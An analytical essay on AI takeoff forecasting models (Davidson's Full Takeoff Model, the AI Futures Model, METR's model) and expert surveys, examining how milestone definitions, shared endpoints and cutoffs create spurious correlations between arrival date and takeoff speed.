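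Kwa's equation raises labour to a power of about 0.21, so replacing staff with AI speeds up software research about three times as much in 2040 as in 2030. But before automation, software efficiency was doubling every ten months in the 2040 case instead of every five, so software progress right after automation is about 1.5 times as fast as in the 2030 case. By this rough calculation, the larger compute stock outweighs the slower growth, at least at first.

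### Investment before a short-timeline takeoff

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds up progress in spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, all measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). In the model, an explosive takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level, equivalent to 10³⁶ FLOP. A developer who spends more needs less software progress to reach that level, so more of the possible software gains remain for takeoff.

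Higher spending also buys a larger cluster for running AI researchers. The model assumes that 100 times the training budget allows ten times as many copies of the AI researcher, because part of the budget goes into a bigger AI model, which takes more compute to run. Because of diminishing returns, ten times as many copies make software progress about three times as fast.

When the model's developers use up their room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff, peak takeoff speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year, but only from 25.5 to 28 without the extra copies. The model's creator chose several parameters arbitrarily, and presents the direction of the change as more meaningful than the speeds. The creator also raised investment growth in the Full Takeoff Model and saw the expected trend, but didn't treat this as confirmation.

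If AI arrives soon, extra early investment brings takeoff forward and makes it faster. If AI arrives late, developers will have reached their spending limit anyway, so investing early changes neither the date nor the speed unless it also speeds up research. The model also predicts that takeoff would be slower if AI arrived soon on a smaller cluster, which would run fewer copies. Early arrival can therefore go with either a faster or a slower takeoff, depending on whether extra spending caused the early arrival.

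A commenter objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, when it grows with the world's production of AI chips. Spending more now would leave less time for that room to grow. The objection weakens the warning about early investment and supports Kokotajlo's argument that waiting lets compute build up.

### How much room software has left

A large stock of compute speeds up software research at first. But unless the feedback from AI is self-sustaining, diminishing returns slow progress towards the pace that growth in compute and staff can support, which is slower in 2040 than in 2030. Without self-sustaining feedback, a late takeoff would be faster only if AI reached the final milestone before progress slowed.

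How far a takeoff in 2040 gets depends on how much software can still improve. On Kwa's schedule, with no help from AI, software efficiency would improve by nearly four OOMs between 2030 and 2040, so a developer in 2040 would have that much less left to gain. Forethought estimates that 6 to 16 OOMs of improvement remain beyond the first fully automated lab, so those four OOMs could be anywhere from about a quarter to about two-thirds of the total. GATE's default limit is far lower, at 10,000 times the software efficiency of 2025. At Kwa's rate of fivefold a year, software would reach that limit in late 2030 if progress didn't slow, but in GATE the rate of progress has already halved by the time software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025. If the limit is really that low, a takeoff in 2040 would depend almost entirely on new chips.

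The reason for the delay also matters. The table compares three possible reasons, assuming that AI's research can't sustain itself indefinitely on fixed compute.

| Why AI arrives late | Compute when AI arrives | Room left in software | Takeoff compared with an early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment or chip supply slowed | Smaller stock than forecast, growing slowly | Less than today | Probably slower |
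| Full automation needs more compute than expected | Large stock, growing slowly | Much of it used up | Slower up to human level, uncertain afterwards |
| Researchers lacked a key idea | Large stock, growing slowly | Large, because the new method is still inefficient | Probably faster |

Kokotajlo's argument is strongest in the last case. In the middle case, AI that takes more compute to train probably also takes more to run, so a larger stock might not support many more copies. Developers may also be unable to use the whole stock for one training run. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who find that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs larger than about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Spare chips could still run experiments and copies of the AI.

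The argument also assumes that investors keep paying during a long wait. At GATE's depreciation rate, a chip lasts a little over three years on average. If spending levelled off and chips stopped improving, the stock would settle at about three years' worth of purchases. A developer could then reach the 2040s with little more compute than it had in the 2030s, so a late takeoff would have neither fast compute growth nor a large stock of chips.

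## Can the choice of milestones create a correlation by itself?

Yes, because the date and the duration in a forecast usually share a milestone, and this overlap alone can produce a positive or negative correlation. Leaving out runs in which AI arrives very late also changes the correlation, as does combining forecasts from people who use the same words for different milestones. These effects can appear even if no input speeds up both arrival and takeoff.

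### When the date includes the takeoff

Davidson's scatter plot of simulated runs has the year of 100%-AI on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis gives the number of years since AI could automate only 20% of tasks. Takeoff is therefore part of both numbers, because

years until 100%-AI = years until 20%-AI + takeoff

Suppose 20%-AI arrives in either 2030 or 2034, takeoff lasts either two or eight years, and all four combinations are equally likely, so the length of takeoff does not depend on its start date.

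| 20%-AI | Takeoff (years) | 100%-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 2032 |
| 2034 | 2 | 2036 |
| 2030 | 8 | 2038 |
| 2034 | 8 | 2042 |

The two earliest dates for 100%-AI come with two-year takeoffs, and the two latest come with eight-year takeoffs. Takeoff length has a correlation of +0.83 with the date of 100%-AI but zero correlation with the date of 20%-AI.

If the date of 20%-AI and the length of takeoff are independent, the correlation between the length of takeoff and the date of 100%-AI equals the standard deviation of the former divided by that of the latter. Here those standard deviations are 3 and 3.6 years. If the standard deviation of the 20%-AI date were 10 years instead of 2, the correlation would fall to +0.29.

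In Davidson's main simulation, the 10th and 80th percentiles are about 41 years apart for the date of 100%-AI but about seven years apart for the length of takeoff. If the standard deviations have a similar ratio, the overlap alone would produce a correlation of about +0.17. The correlation from overlap is probably somewhat higher, because the date percentiles include runs that never reach 100%-AI and a few takeoffs are very long. A strong relationship in the plot would still need another explanation, such as the training requirement.

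The plot also has no runs that combine an early date with a long takeoff, because AI hadn't reached the 20% mark in 2023. A run that reaches 100%-AI in 2030 can't have a takeoff longer than seven years, while a run that gets there in 2060 can have one of up to 37. This is the limit that a low training requirement puts on the gap, measured in years instead of compute.

The overlap can reverse the sign of the correlation. Suppose the date of 20%-AI has a standard deviation of 10 years, the length of takeoff has a standard deviation of 4 years, and their correlation is −0.2, so that takeoffs tend to be faster when they start later. The correlation between the length of takeoff and the date of 100%-AI is then +0.2. Two people could study the same simulation and reach opposite conclusions if one used the start date of takeoff and the other used the end date.

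The overlap also explains why the effective FLOP gap counts as a same-direction parameter when the compute needed for 20%-AI stays fixed. In that case, a wider gap delays 100%-AI only by lengthening takeoff, which is part of the wait for 100%-AI.

Statisticians call this kind of overlap *mathematical coupling*, and much of the debate about it comes from medicine. Stroke researchers measure a patient's abilities soon after the stroke and again later, and define recovery as the second score minus the first. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* gives the usual demonstration, in which both scores are unrelated random numbers. The first score still has a correlation of about −0.71 with recovery, because researchers subtract it to calculate recovery. Likewise, if a forecaster drew two unrelated dates with the same spread, the time between them would have a correlation of about −0.71 with the first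 date and +0.71 with the second. Real milestones are related, since takeoff can't end before it starts, but the subtraction has the same effect.

Two ratios can also correlate because they share a divisor. According to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that if three random quantities x, y and z vary by the same proportion, x/z and y/z have a correlation of around 0.5, which he called spurious. The simple formulas for arrival and takeoff also share a divisor, the speed at which effective compute grows. But that speed affects both forecasts, so the shared divisor represents a real common cause. In the table above, by contrast, the two columns share only the takeoff itself.

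The correlation in the table is real, since anyone who knew that 100%-AI would arrive in 2032 could correctly infer a two-year takeoff. But nobody will know that date when takeoff begins. People are more likely to notice that AI has reached the 20% mark, and in this example, knowing that doesn't help them predict how long takeoff will last.

### When takeoff starts at the dated milestone

The AI Futures Model forecasts when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive and measures takeoff from there to superintelligence (ASI). A stricter definition of the first milestone gives a later date and a shorter takeoff. Suppose two forecasters agree that an AI company will have an AC at the start of 2031, a superhuman coder (SC) a year later and ASI at the start of 2035. If one counts the AC as automated coding and the other counts the SC, the first forecasts automated coding in 2031 and a four-year takeoff,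 and the second forecasts 2032 and a three-year takeoff. Their forecasts describe the same future, but the later date comes with the faster takeoff.

The choice makes a difference of about this size in the real model. With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Project's median date for the AC is late 2030, and a run with median inputs reaches the SC about a year later, in December 2031. These dates come from different calculations, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the time between the milestones. In a summary of the model in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the middle run takes five years to get from the AC to ASI. Measuring from the SC instead would probably shorten that by about a year.

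But a stricter requirement doesn't always shorten takeoff. In the same comments, one of the model's developers tested several settings that delay the AC, including the time horizon AI needs to qualify and the doubling difficulty growth factor, d.

| Settings changed | AC | ASI | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| d raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Current doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
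| Required horizon at its maximum, d at 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| As above, with a doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

Even with the longest horizon requirement the model allows, ASI moves later along with the AC, so takeoff still lasts about four years. The developer concluded that these settings affect takeoff mainly by changing when it starts, because compute grows more slowly in later years. A flatter coding-automation curve may also have a small effect.

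The requirement behaves this way because in the model it represents how hard an AC is to build. A forecaster who raises it expects the same milestone to take more effective compute, and because the model sets AI's research taste at that milestone separately, the whole path to ASI shifts later. Changing only the milestone's definition would not move the ASI date, so a reader can tell the two changes apart by checking whether the end of takeoff moved when the start did.

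It isn't always clear which kind of change a forecaster has made. Lifland's horizon requirement is about 125 years. One of the project's forecasters agreed with a reader that this was "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and research taste the bottleneck, and said this was a large part of why his own figure was lower. So the forecasters disagree partly about what AI has to do before takeoff starts, and perhaps also about how hard that is.

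Expert surveys offer a small test of how people forecast a takeoff measured from a dated milestone. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans two years and 30 years after that. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but the median probabilities stayed at 10% for two years and 60% for 30 years. As a group, the researchers expected AI sooner but did not expect a faster or slower takeoff. Different people answered each year, so individual researchers' views on timing and takeoff speed could still be linked.

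### When only completed takeoffs count

Davidson reports takeoff only for runs that reach 100%-AI by 2100. A run can miss this cutoff because takeoff starts late, lasts a long time, or both. The next example has four equally likely runs, and start date and takeoff length are again independent.

| 20%-AI | Takeoff (years) | 100%-AI | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 5 | 2055 | Yes |
| 2050 | 25 | 2075 | Yes |
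| 2080 | 5 | 2085 | Yes |
| 2080 | 25 | 2105 | No |

Takeoff averages 15 years across all four runs. Removing the last run lowers the average to just under 12 years. It also creates a correlation of −0.5 between the date of 20%-AI and takeoff length, because a takeoff that starts in 2080 counts only if it is short. The correlation between takeoff length and the date of 100%-AI falls from +0.55 to +0.19.

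The cutoff could have the opposite effect in Davidson's simulation, because he expects very late arrivals to come with narrow gaps. If most of the runs it excludes have short takeoffs, the cutoff makes the typical takeoff look longer and strengthens the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. The published percentiles don't show which runs are missing.

Survey questions can have cutoffs too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. The chance by 2065, the experts' 75% point, similarly falls to about 60%, which puts the date with an even chance overall in the late 2050s. This is approximate,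 because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it shows that the cutoff can move a headline date by several years. A forecaster who paired the 2050 date with a takeoff estimate covering all outcomes would be combining an estimate that assumes AGI before 2100 with one that doesn't.

### When forecasters mean different things

Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will reach the 20% mark in 2028, be able to do all remote work in 2034 and be able to do all work, including physical jobs, in 2050. One defines full automation as all remote work and reports 2034 and a six-year takeoff. The other includes physical jobs and reports 2050 and a 22-year takeoff. In the pooled forecasts, later arrival goes with slower takeoff, although the forecasters agree on all three dates.

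Pooling can also hide the relationship that forecasters actually believe in. The next example has two forecasters for each definition.

| Definition of full automation | Date | Takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | 2032 | 5 |
| Remote work | 2036 | 3 |
| All work | 2048 | 20 |
| All work | 2052 | 18 |

Under either definition, the forecaster with the later date expects the shorter takeoff. But pooling the forecasts under both definitions gives a correlation of +0.93 between date and takeoff length, because changing the definition shifts the numbers much more than changing the forecaster does. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

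Grace and colleagues' survey shows how much the wording can matter. They asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 researchers when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The median answers were 2047 and 2116 respectively, the dates that Sarma and colleagues compared. Since jobs consist of tasks, the two milestones should be close together. Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption, so deployment time shouldn't explain the gap either.

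Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which has been more than 60 years in all three surveys since 2016. Respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption, or considered physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Working through these examples may have made full automation seem further away.

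If the two questions describe nearly the same event, the time between the answers isn't a forecast of how long anything will take. Treating the two milestones as the start and end of a takeoff would then create a correlation between earlier arrival and faster takeoff. In 2022 the dates were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart, and in 2023 they were only 69 years apart. The researchers would seem to have moved arrival 13 years earlier and shortened takeoff by 35 years.

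The question format also affects the dates. Half the respondents were given three years and estimated the probability that machines could do every task by each one. The other half were given three probabilities and estimated the years. The date with a 50% chance was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight in their combined forecast, so a study that used only one format would report a noticeably different date for the same milestone.

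Two forecasts of different milestones can also match by accident. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047 for AGI, the same year that researchers in the 2023 survey gave for all tasks. But the institute counts AI as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. This AI can cost up to five times as much as human labour, whereas the machines in the 2023 survey had to be cheaper than people. The institute also asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it arrives.

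Definitions can't always be ordered from loose to strict. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticises the definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus as too strict because it requires abilities in robotics, which are lagging, and too loose because it doesn't require the ability to work independently on long projects. AI could therefore do most remote jobs before it met the definition, or meet the definition without being able to do most remote jobs. Adding a fixed number of years for each "stricter" definition wouldn't correct for the difference here.

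### Economy-wide and research-task takeoffs

The length of takeoff depends on which tasks the forecaster counts, even when the percentages are the same. Davidson's median takeoff is 2.9 years for tasks across the economy and 4.3 years for tasks in AI research and development. The research takeoff is longer because some runs assume research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those runs, AI passes the 20% mark for research earlier, while progress is still slow.

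In the next illustration, research tasks need a tenth as much effective compute as economy-wide tasks. AI can do 20% of research tasks at 10³¹ FLOP and all of them at 10³⁵. For economy-wide tasks, the thresholds are 10³² and 10³⁶. Progress gets faster as AI takes over more of the research.

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Speed (OOMs a year) | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ to 10³² | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10³² to 10³³ | 0.8 | 1.25 |
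| 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 1 | 1 |
| 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ | 4 | 0.25 |

Takeoff lasts 4.75 years for research tasks (the first four rows) and three years for economy-wide tasks (the last four), though both gaps are four OOMs wide. The two takeoffs finish only three months apart. Most of the difference in length comes from the slow first OOM, which only the research takeoff includes.

Now suppose research is no easier to automate than other work, so that each speed applies one OOM later. AI still reaches 20% of economy-wide tasks in the same year, but economy-wide takeoff lengthens from three years to 4.75, so full automation of the economy arrives 1.75 years later. Research takeoff stays at 4.75 years. A forecaster who is unsure how easy research is to automate will therefore find that earlier full automation of the economy goes with faster economy-wide takeoff, while research takeoff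 doesn't change.

The choice of milestones also affects comparisons between models. METR's eight-parameter model covers only AI research, so Davidson's 4.3 years is a closer comparison than his headline figure of about three. His personal forecasts differ similarly, with medians of three years for the whole economy and five for research.

### Separating the milestones from the forecast

The simplest improvement is to report each takeoff with its start date. In the first example, this removes the false correlation completely. It also matches how people will use the forecast, since they'll have to decide what to do when takeoff begins. But uncertainty about where the starting milestone lies can still produce a negative correlation, because moving it later shortens the takeoff that remains.

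A forecaster who prefers to date the end of takeoff can compare the result with the correlation that the overlap would produce anyway. Stroke researchers have adopted a similar idea. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* explains that if patients' first and second scores are unrelated, the correlation between the first score and recovery should be tested against −0.71 rather than zero. For a takeoff simulation, the forecaster could add each run's start date to the takeoff length from another run chosen at random, then recalculate the correlation using these new end dates. Any correlation in the original results beyond this baseline comes from a real link between start dates and takeoff lengths in the model.

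That paper also discusses Oldham's method, which replaces the first score with the average of both. Here, that would mean comparing takeoff with the date halfway between the two milestones. The resulting correlation is zero only if the two dates are equally spread out. In the first example it is +0.6, because the halfway date still includes half of the takeoff, so this method is less useful here than dating the start.

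Reporting results for several pairs of milestones shows whether a result depends on the choice of one pair. Besides his two takeoff measures, Davidson suggests looking at how fast quantities such as software efficiency are changing at fixed times before full automation. In his median results, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. These figures don't depend on which milestone marks the start of takeoff, but they still depend on the definition of 100%-AI. The median for each quantity may also come from a different run.

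Some pairs of milestones may not come in a fixed order. Davidson thinks AI might become able to kill everyone if it wanted to before it actually adds $10 trillion a year to GDP, because companies could take years to deploy AI widely. A forecaster who measures takeoff from the economic milestone to the capability milestone could then get a negative duration for a fast takeoff in capabilities.

A forecaster can show the effect of a cutoff by reporting the share of runs that miss it and taking the date and takeoff medians from the same set of runs. Runs that pass the 20% mark but don't finish by 2100 are still informative. For example, a takeoff that starts in 2080 and hasn't finished by the cutoff has lasted at least 20 years, so counting it as "20 years or more" is better than leaving it out.

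For forecasts by different people, the solution is to compare only those that share a definition. FutureSearch does this in a chart of how researchers' timelines have changed, using forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart also follows each researcher over time. If someone keeps the same definition but changes both their date and their takeoff estimate, the change reflects a new belief about AI, though the overlap between the two numbers can still explain part of why they moved together.

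## What do the published simulations show about date and duration together?

In both main simulations, runs with an early arrival date tend to have a short takeoff, but many runs break the pattern. The most direct published evidence comes from the December 2025 AI Futures Model. Among the runs that reached a superhuman coder (SC) in 2027, 35% had feedback from AI to AI research at least as strong as *AI 2027* had assumed, compared with about 17% of all runs.

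### The Full Takeoff Model

The simulated takeoff from 20%-AI to 100%-AI lasts 0.8 years at the 10th percentile, 2.9 years at the median and 12.5 years at the 90th. Davidson also published a personal forecast, which he made by adjusting these results by eye. The table gives both in years.

| Percentile | Whole economy, simulated | Whole economy, Davidson's forecast | AI research and development, simulated | AI research and development, Davidson's forecast |
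|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

The adjustments allow mainly for sudden jumps in capability near the human level, most of which the model can't represent, and for delays in training and deploying advanced AI, which it leaves out. The medians hardly change, but the spread grows. For the whole economy, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th rises from 16 to 67. A jump near the human level would also bring the arrival date forward, and a delay during takeoff would push it back, so both omissions probably make the simulated link between early arrival and fast takeoff too weak. Davidson gives no dates with the adjusted percentiles, so readers can't work out the link from them.

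In Davidson's model, takeoff ends when 100%-AI arrives, and the median year for that is 2043. His plot of takeoff length against the year 100%-AI arrives therefore shows a relationship that comes partly from the shared endpoint. His other plot avoids this by putting the training requirement on the horizontal axis instead of the date, and he calls the relationship there strong.

His two simulations with different requirements give a rough idea of the size of the effect. When the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Takeoff shortened by about an eighth of a year for each year of earlier arrival, so someone who moves their arrival date four years earlier should shorten a three-year takeoff by only about six months.

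### The AI Futures Model

With Eli Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from the Automated Coder (AC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it does so in less than three years. Lifland then raised these to 30% and 60%. The next table splits the same figures into separate ranges.

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's adjusted forecast |
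|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years | 57% | 40% |

Most of the probability he moved went to takeoffs of one to three years, which are long enough for AI to start speeding up chip production and the wider economy. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to switch to research that needs less compute for experiments. He thinks unknown flaws in the model would on balance make takeoff slower, but that other considerations outweigh them.

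He moved the date the other way, shifting the median AC from late 2030 to mid 2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. So his adjustments combine a later arrival with a faster takeoff, although in the model's own runs later arrivals tend to have slower takeoffs. He had separate reasons for the two changes, and they don't contradict each other. But his adjusted median date and adjusted takeoff chances are probably a less common combination in the simulation than a reader would expect from either number alone.

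The 35% and 17% figures compare runs by the strength of their feedback, measured as the ratio between successive doubling times of AI's research speedup when only taste improves. This ratio was about 0.7 with *AI 2027*'s median inputs, and the runs in the 17% had a ratio at least that low.

By Bayes' rule, these shares also imply that a run with strong feedback was about 2.6 times as likely as a run without it to reach an SC in 2027. That figure is the ratio of the odds of strong feedback among runs that reach an SC that year (35 to 65) to the odds among all runs (17 to 83).

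Such early runs are uncommon. The model gives only a 9% chance of an SC before the median date of the *AI 2027* model it replaced. If a tenth of all runs reach an SC in 2027, strong feedback appears in about 15% of the rest. The headline 17% therefore mostly describes later arrivals and is a poor guide for anyone preparing for 2027.

Compute growth and better coding also shorten takeoff, so some runs with weak feedback still have a fast takeoff, especially in the late 2020s, when the model's compute is growing fast. In 38% of all runs, takeoff from the SC to ASI is at least as fast as the old model's median. The new model gives less weight than the old one to very fast and very slow takeoffs, and the project thinks this is mainly because the new model includes compute growth.

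### Newer runs

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, so a better algorithm improves the company's AI only after the company has trained a model with it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs rarer. Since very fast takeoffs are more common when AI arrives early, the change may also weaken the link between date and duration for early arrival dates.

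Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident about early arrival, so he cut the probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He then reweighted whole runs to match these probabilities, which kept each run's arrival date paired with its takeoff duration.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of runs reach an AC before 2030, and that takeoff lasts less than a year in 50% of those runs and 20% of later ones. The overall chance of a takeoff that short is 41%. If the forecaster lowers the weight of the early runs to 60%, the chance falls to 38%, without any separate judgement about takeoff.

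Halstead also adjusted the takeoff lengths, which he measured to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). TED-AI matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and comes before ASI. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he gave each run a maximum takeoff, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. On average, these limits shorten a 12-year takeoff to 7.25 years, lengthen a three-month takeoff to nearly four months and leave a one-year takeoff unchanged. He set them without regard to the arrival date. Long takeoffs are more common in runs where AI arrives late and very short ones in runs where it arrives early, so both limits probably weaken the correlation between date and duration.

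### How much correlation would independent inputs leave?

Sampling the inputs independently would weaken the correlation between date and duration but wouldn't remove it. Some of the correlation comes from inputs that act both before and after automation, some from correlations the forecasters set by hand between inputs, and some from discarding certain input combinations in the simulation.

On the AI Futures Model's website, raising the doubling difficulty growth factor from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthens the takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. Only one input changes, so the correlations set by hand between inputs can't explain the longer takeoff. It comes from the shared mechanism, in which the AC arrives later and takeoff then falls in years when compute grows more slowly.

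METR's eight-parameter model offers another test, because Thomas Kwa drew its underlying assumptions independently. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, two times follow from his logistic curve:

- years until AI can do half of research tasks ∝ (1/v) × ln((1 − f) / f)
- years from 50% to 99% ∝ (1/v) × ln 99

Here v is the automation velocity and f is the share of research tasks AI can do today. Kwa gives both 1/v and f triangular distributions, in which values near the peak are the most likely. If both peaks are in the middle of their ranges, the two times have a correlation of about +0.4. Overlap doesn't contribute to this correlation, because the second time begins when the first ends. The correlation between the interval and the date of 99% automation would be about +0.98, nearly all of it because that date includes the interval.

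This calculation leaves out the speedup from automation, uncertainty about beta and the slowdown in compute after 2029. It shows that automation velocity alone can produce a moderate correlation, even when the inputs are uncorrelated.

The AI Futures Project doesn't report how much of the 35% result comes from the shared inputs and how much comes from the correlation it set by hand between progress in coding and in research taste. Someone who doubts that the two skills improve together should expect less than a doubling, though probably still some increase.

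Rejecting impossible combinations has a different justification. Suppose a forecaster independently draws a training requirement of 10³⁰, 10³³, 10³⁶ or 10³⁹ FLOP and a gap of 2, 5 or 8 orders of magnitude, with the values in each set equally likely. The forecaster then redraws the gap whenever 20%-AI would need less than 10²⁷ FLOP, because AI at that level would already have been within reach in 2023.

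| Training requirement (FLOP) | Gaps that survive (OOMs) | Average gap (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2 | 2 |
| 10³³ | 2, 5 | 3.5 |
| 10³⁶ | 2, 5, 8 | 5 |
| 10³⁹ | 2, 5, 8 | 5 |

Requirement and gap are uncorrelated in the original draws, but have a correlation of about +0.5 in the draws that are kept. Davidson's rule works the same way but uses a different test to reject draws. This part of the correlation comes from an observation about what AI could do, so a forecaster shouldn't remove it just to make the inputs independent.

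Davidson's sensitivity tests don't show how much each input contributes. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* asked for the correlation, across all Monte Carlo runs, between each input and each of the two forecasts. For independent inputs with roughly linear effects, those figures would be enough to work it out:

Corr(date, duration) ≈ Σᵢ Corr(date, xᵢ) × Corr(duration, xᵢ)

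An input that correlates at 0.6 with the date and 0.5 with the duration would add 0.30 to the sum, and one with correlations of −0.4 and 0.5 would subtract 0.20. If the sum were well below the correlation between date and duration in the runs, the difference would come from dependence between the inputs or from nonlinear effects.

The reviewer also made the request because Davidson varied one input while holding the rest at their defaults, and the result is misleading if that input matters more at other settings. Such a test would miss the combined effect in Kwa's model, where a high beta or slow automation alone pushes the median past 2036 only if it is extreme, but the two together do so at less extreme values.

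### Quoting a date and a duration together

The next table has nine invented runs, all equally likely, in which early arrivals tend to have shorter takeoffs.

| Runs | AC arrives | Takeoff to ASI (years) | Median AC | Median takeoff (years) | Median ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest three | 2027, 2028, 2029 | 1, 1, 4 | 2028 | 1 | 2029 |
| Middle three | 2031, 2032, 2034 | 2, 7, 3 | 2032 | 3 | 2037 |
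| Latest three | 2038, 2044, 2055 | 6, 2, 12 | 2044 | 6 | 2046 |
| All nine | | | 2032 | 3 | 2037 |

A report that quotes only "AC in 2032, takeoff of three years" implies ASI in 2035, but the median for ASI is 2037. The run that reaches an AC in 2032 has a seven-year takeoff. Someone using that report to prepare for an AC in 2028 would also plan for a three-year takeoff, although two of the three early runs have a takeoff of only one year.

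*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast companies should develop AI, models a takeoff of a single length, 1.5 years. This is the AI Futures Project's estimate of the time from the AC to TED-AI if companies proceed at full speed without regulation, a condition the paper keeps. But the estimate isn't tied to an arrival date. The project's model would lean towards a shorter takeoff if the AC arrived in 2027, and a longer one if it arrived in the late 2030s. A policy that looks safe with 1.5 years of warning might not be safe if the AC arrives early, when there is also the least time to prepare.

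Combining one model's date with another's duration introduces a different error. Takeoff starts at the AC date in the AI Futures Model, but it ends in 2043 in Davidson's. Sarma and colleagues describe Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, but he measures the years leading up to human-level AI. Following their description would put his 2.9 years after 2043 instead of before it.

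A conditional forecast needs to specify the model and its version, the forecaster whose inputs it uses, both milestones, and the condition. An example is "In the December 2025 AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, 35% of runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027 have feedback at least as strong as *AI 2027* assumed, compared with about 17% of all runs." Readers also need to know whether the figure comes straight from the model or includes the forecaster's adjustments.

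The 35% chance of strong feedback given an SC in 2027 is different from the chance of an SC in 2027 given strong feedback. If a tenth of runs reach an SC in 2027, the second chance is 0.35 × 0.10 ÷ 0.17, or about 21%. When a source publishes only separate medians, it is safest to say that the median duration covers all arrival dates and that the model links earlier arrival to shorter takeoff.

### How far to trust the joint results

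Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, conclude that neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's has had systematic independent replication or adversarial stress-testing. They want outside institutions to test such models as thoroughly as climate and macroeconomic models are tested. They also point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to show whether its probabilities are well calibrated.

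Anyone can rerun Davidson's model with different inputs on the website described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. But Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the published simulations, so these reruns use the same program. An independent replication would rebuild the program from the equations and could catch errors in the original code.

Outsiders found such errors in the *AI 2027* forecast, and the AI Futures Project corrected one of its own in August 2026. Its code had assumed that progress today is as fast as it would be if people did all the work. AI now speeds up research enough to make this assumption wrong, and the project calculates that keeping it would have made the forecast date for the AC too early.

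METR's model is the closest thing to an outside check on the AI Futures Model, and Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. But he built METR's model in about 15 hours and based it on the larger one, with a similar compute path after 2030. It also leaves out superhuman research taste, so it supports the dates but provides little evidence about the time from the AC to ASI or about the taste feedback that the 35% result measures.

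Past data can't fill that gap. Kwa doubts that anyone can usefully test his model on the years before 2026, because the model is mainly about the effects of automating AI research, and AI did little of that research before 2025. The same problem affects any estimate of how date and duration move together, since part of the link comes from automation speeding up research.

Davidson's reviewer suggested some tests of the model. One is to start it in 2012 and compare its next ten years with what happened, though Davidson probably chose some inputs to fit those years. Another is to weight tasks by their economic value in 2000 or 2010 instead of 2020, to see whether the choice of year matters. The reviewer also wanted a list of surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. None of these would test a complete takeoff, but a model that failed them would deserve less trust on takeoff.

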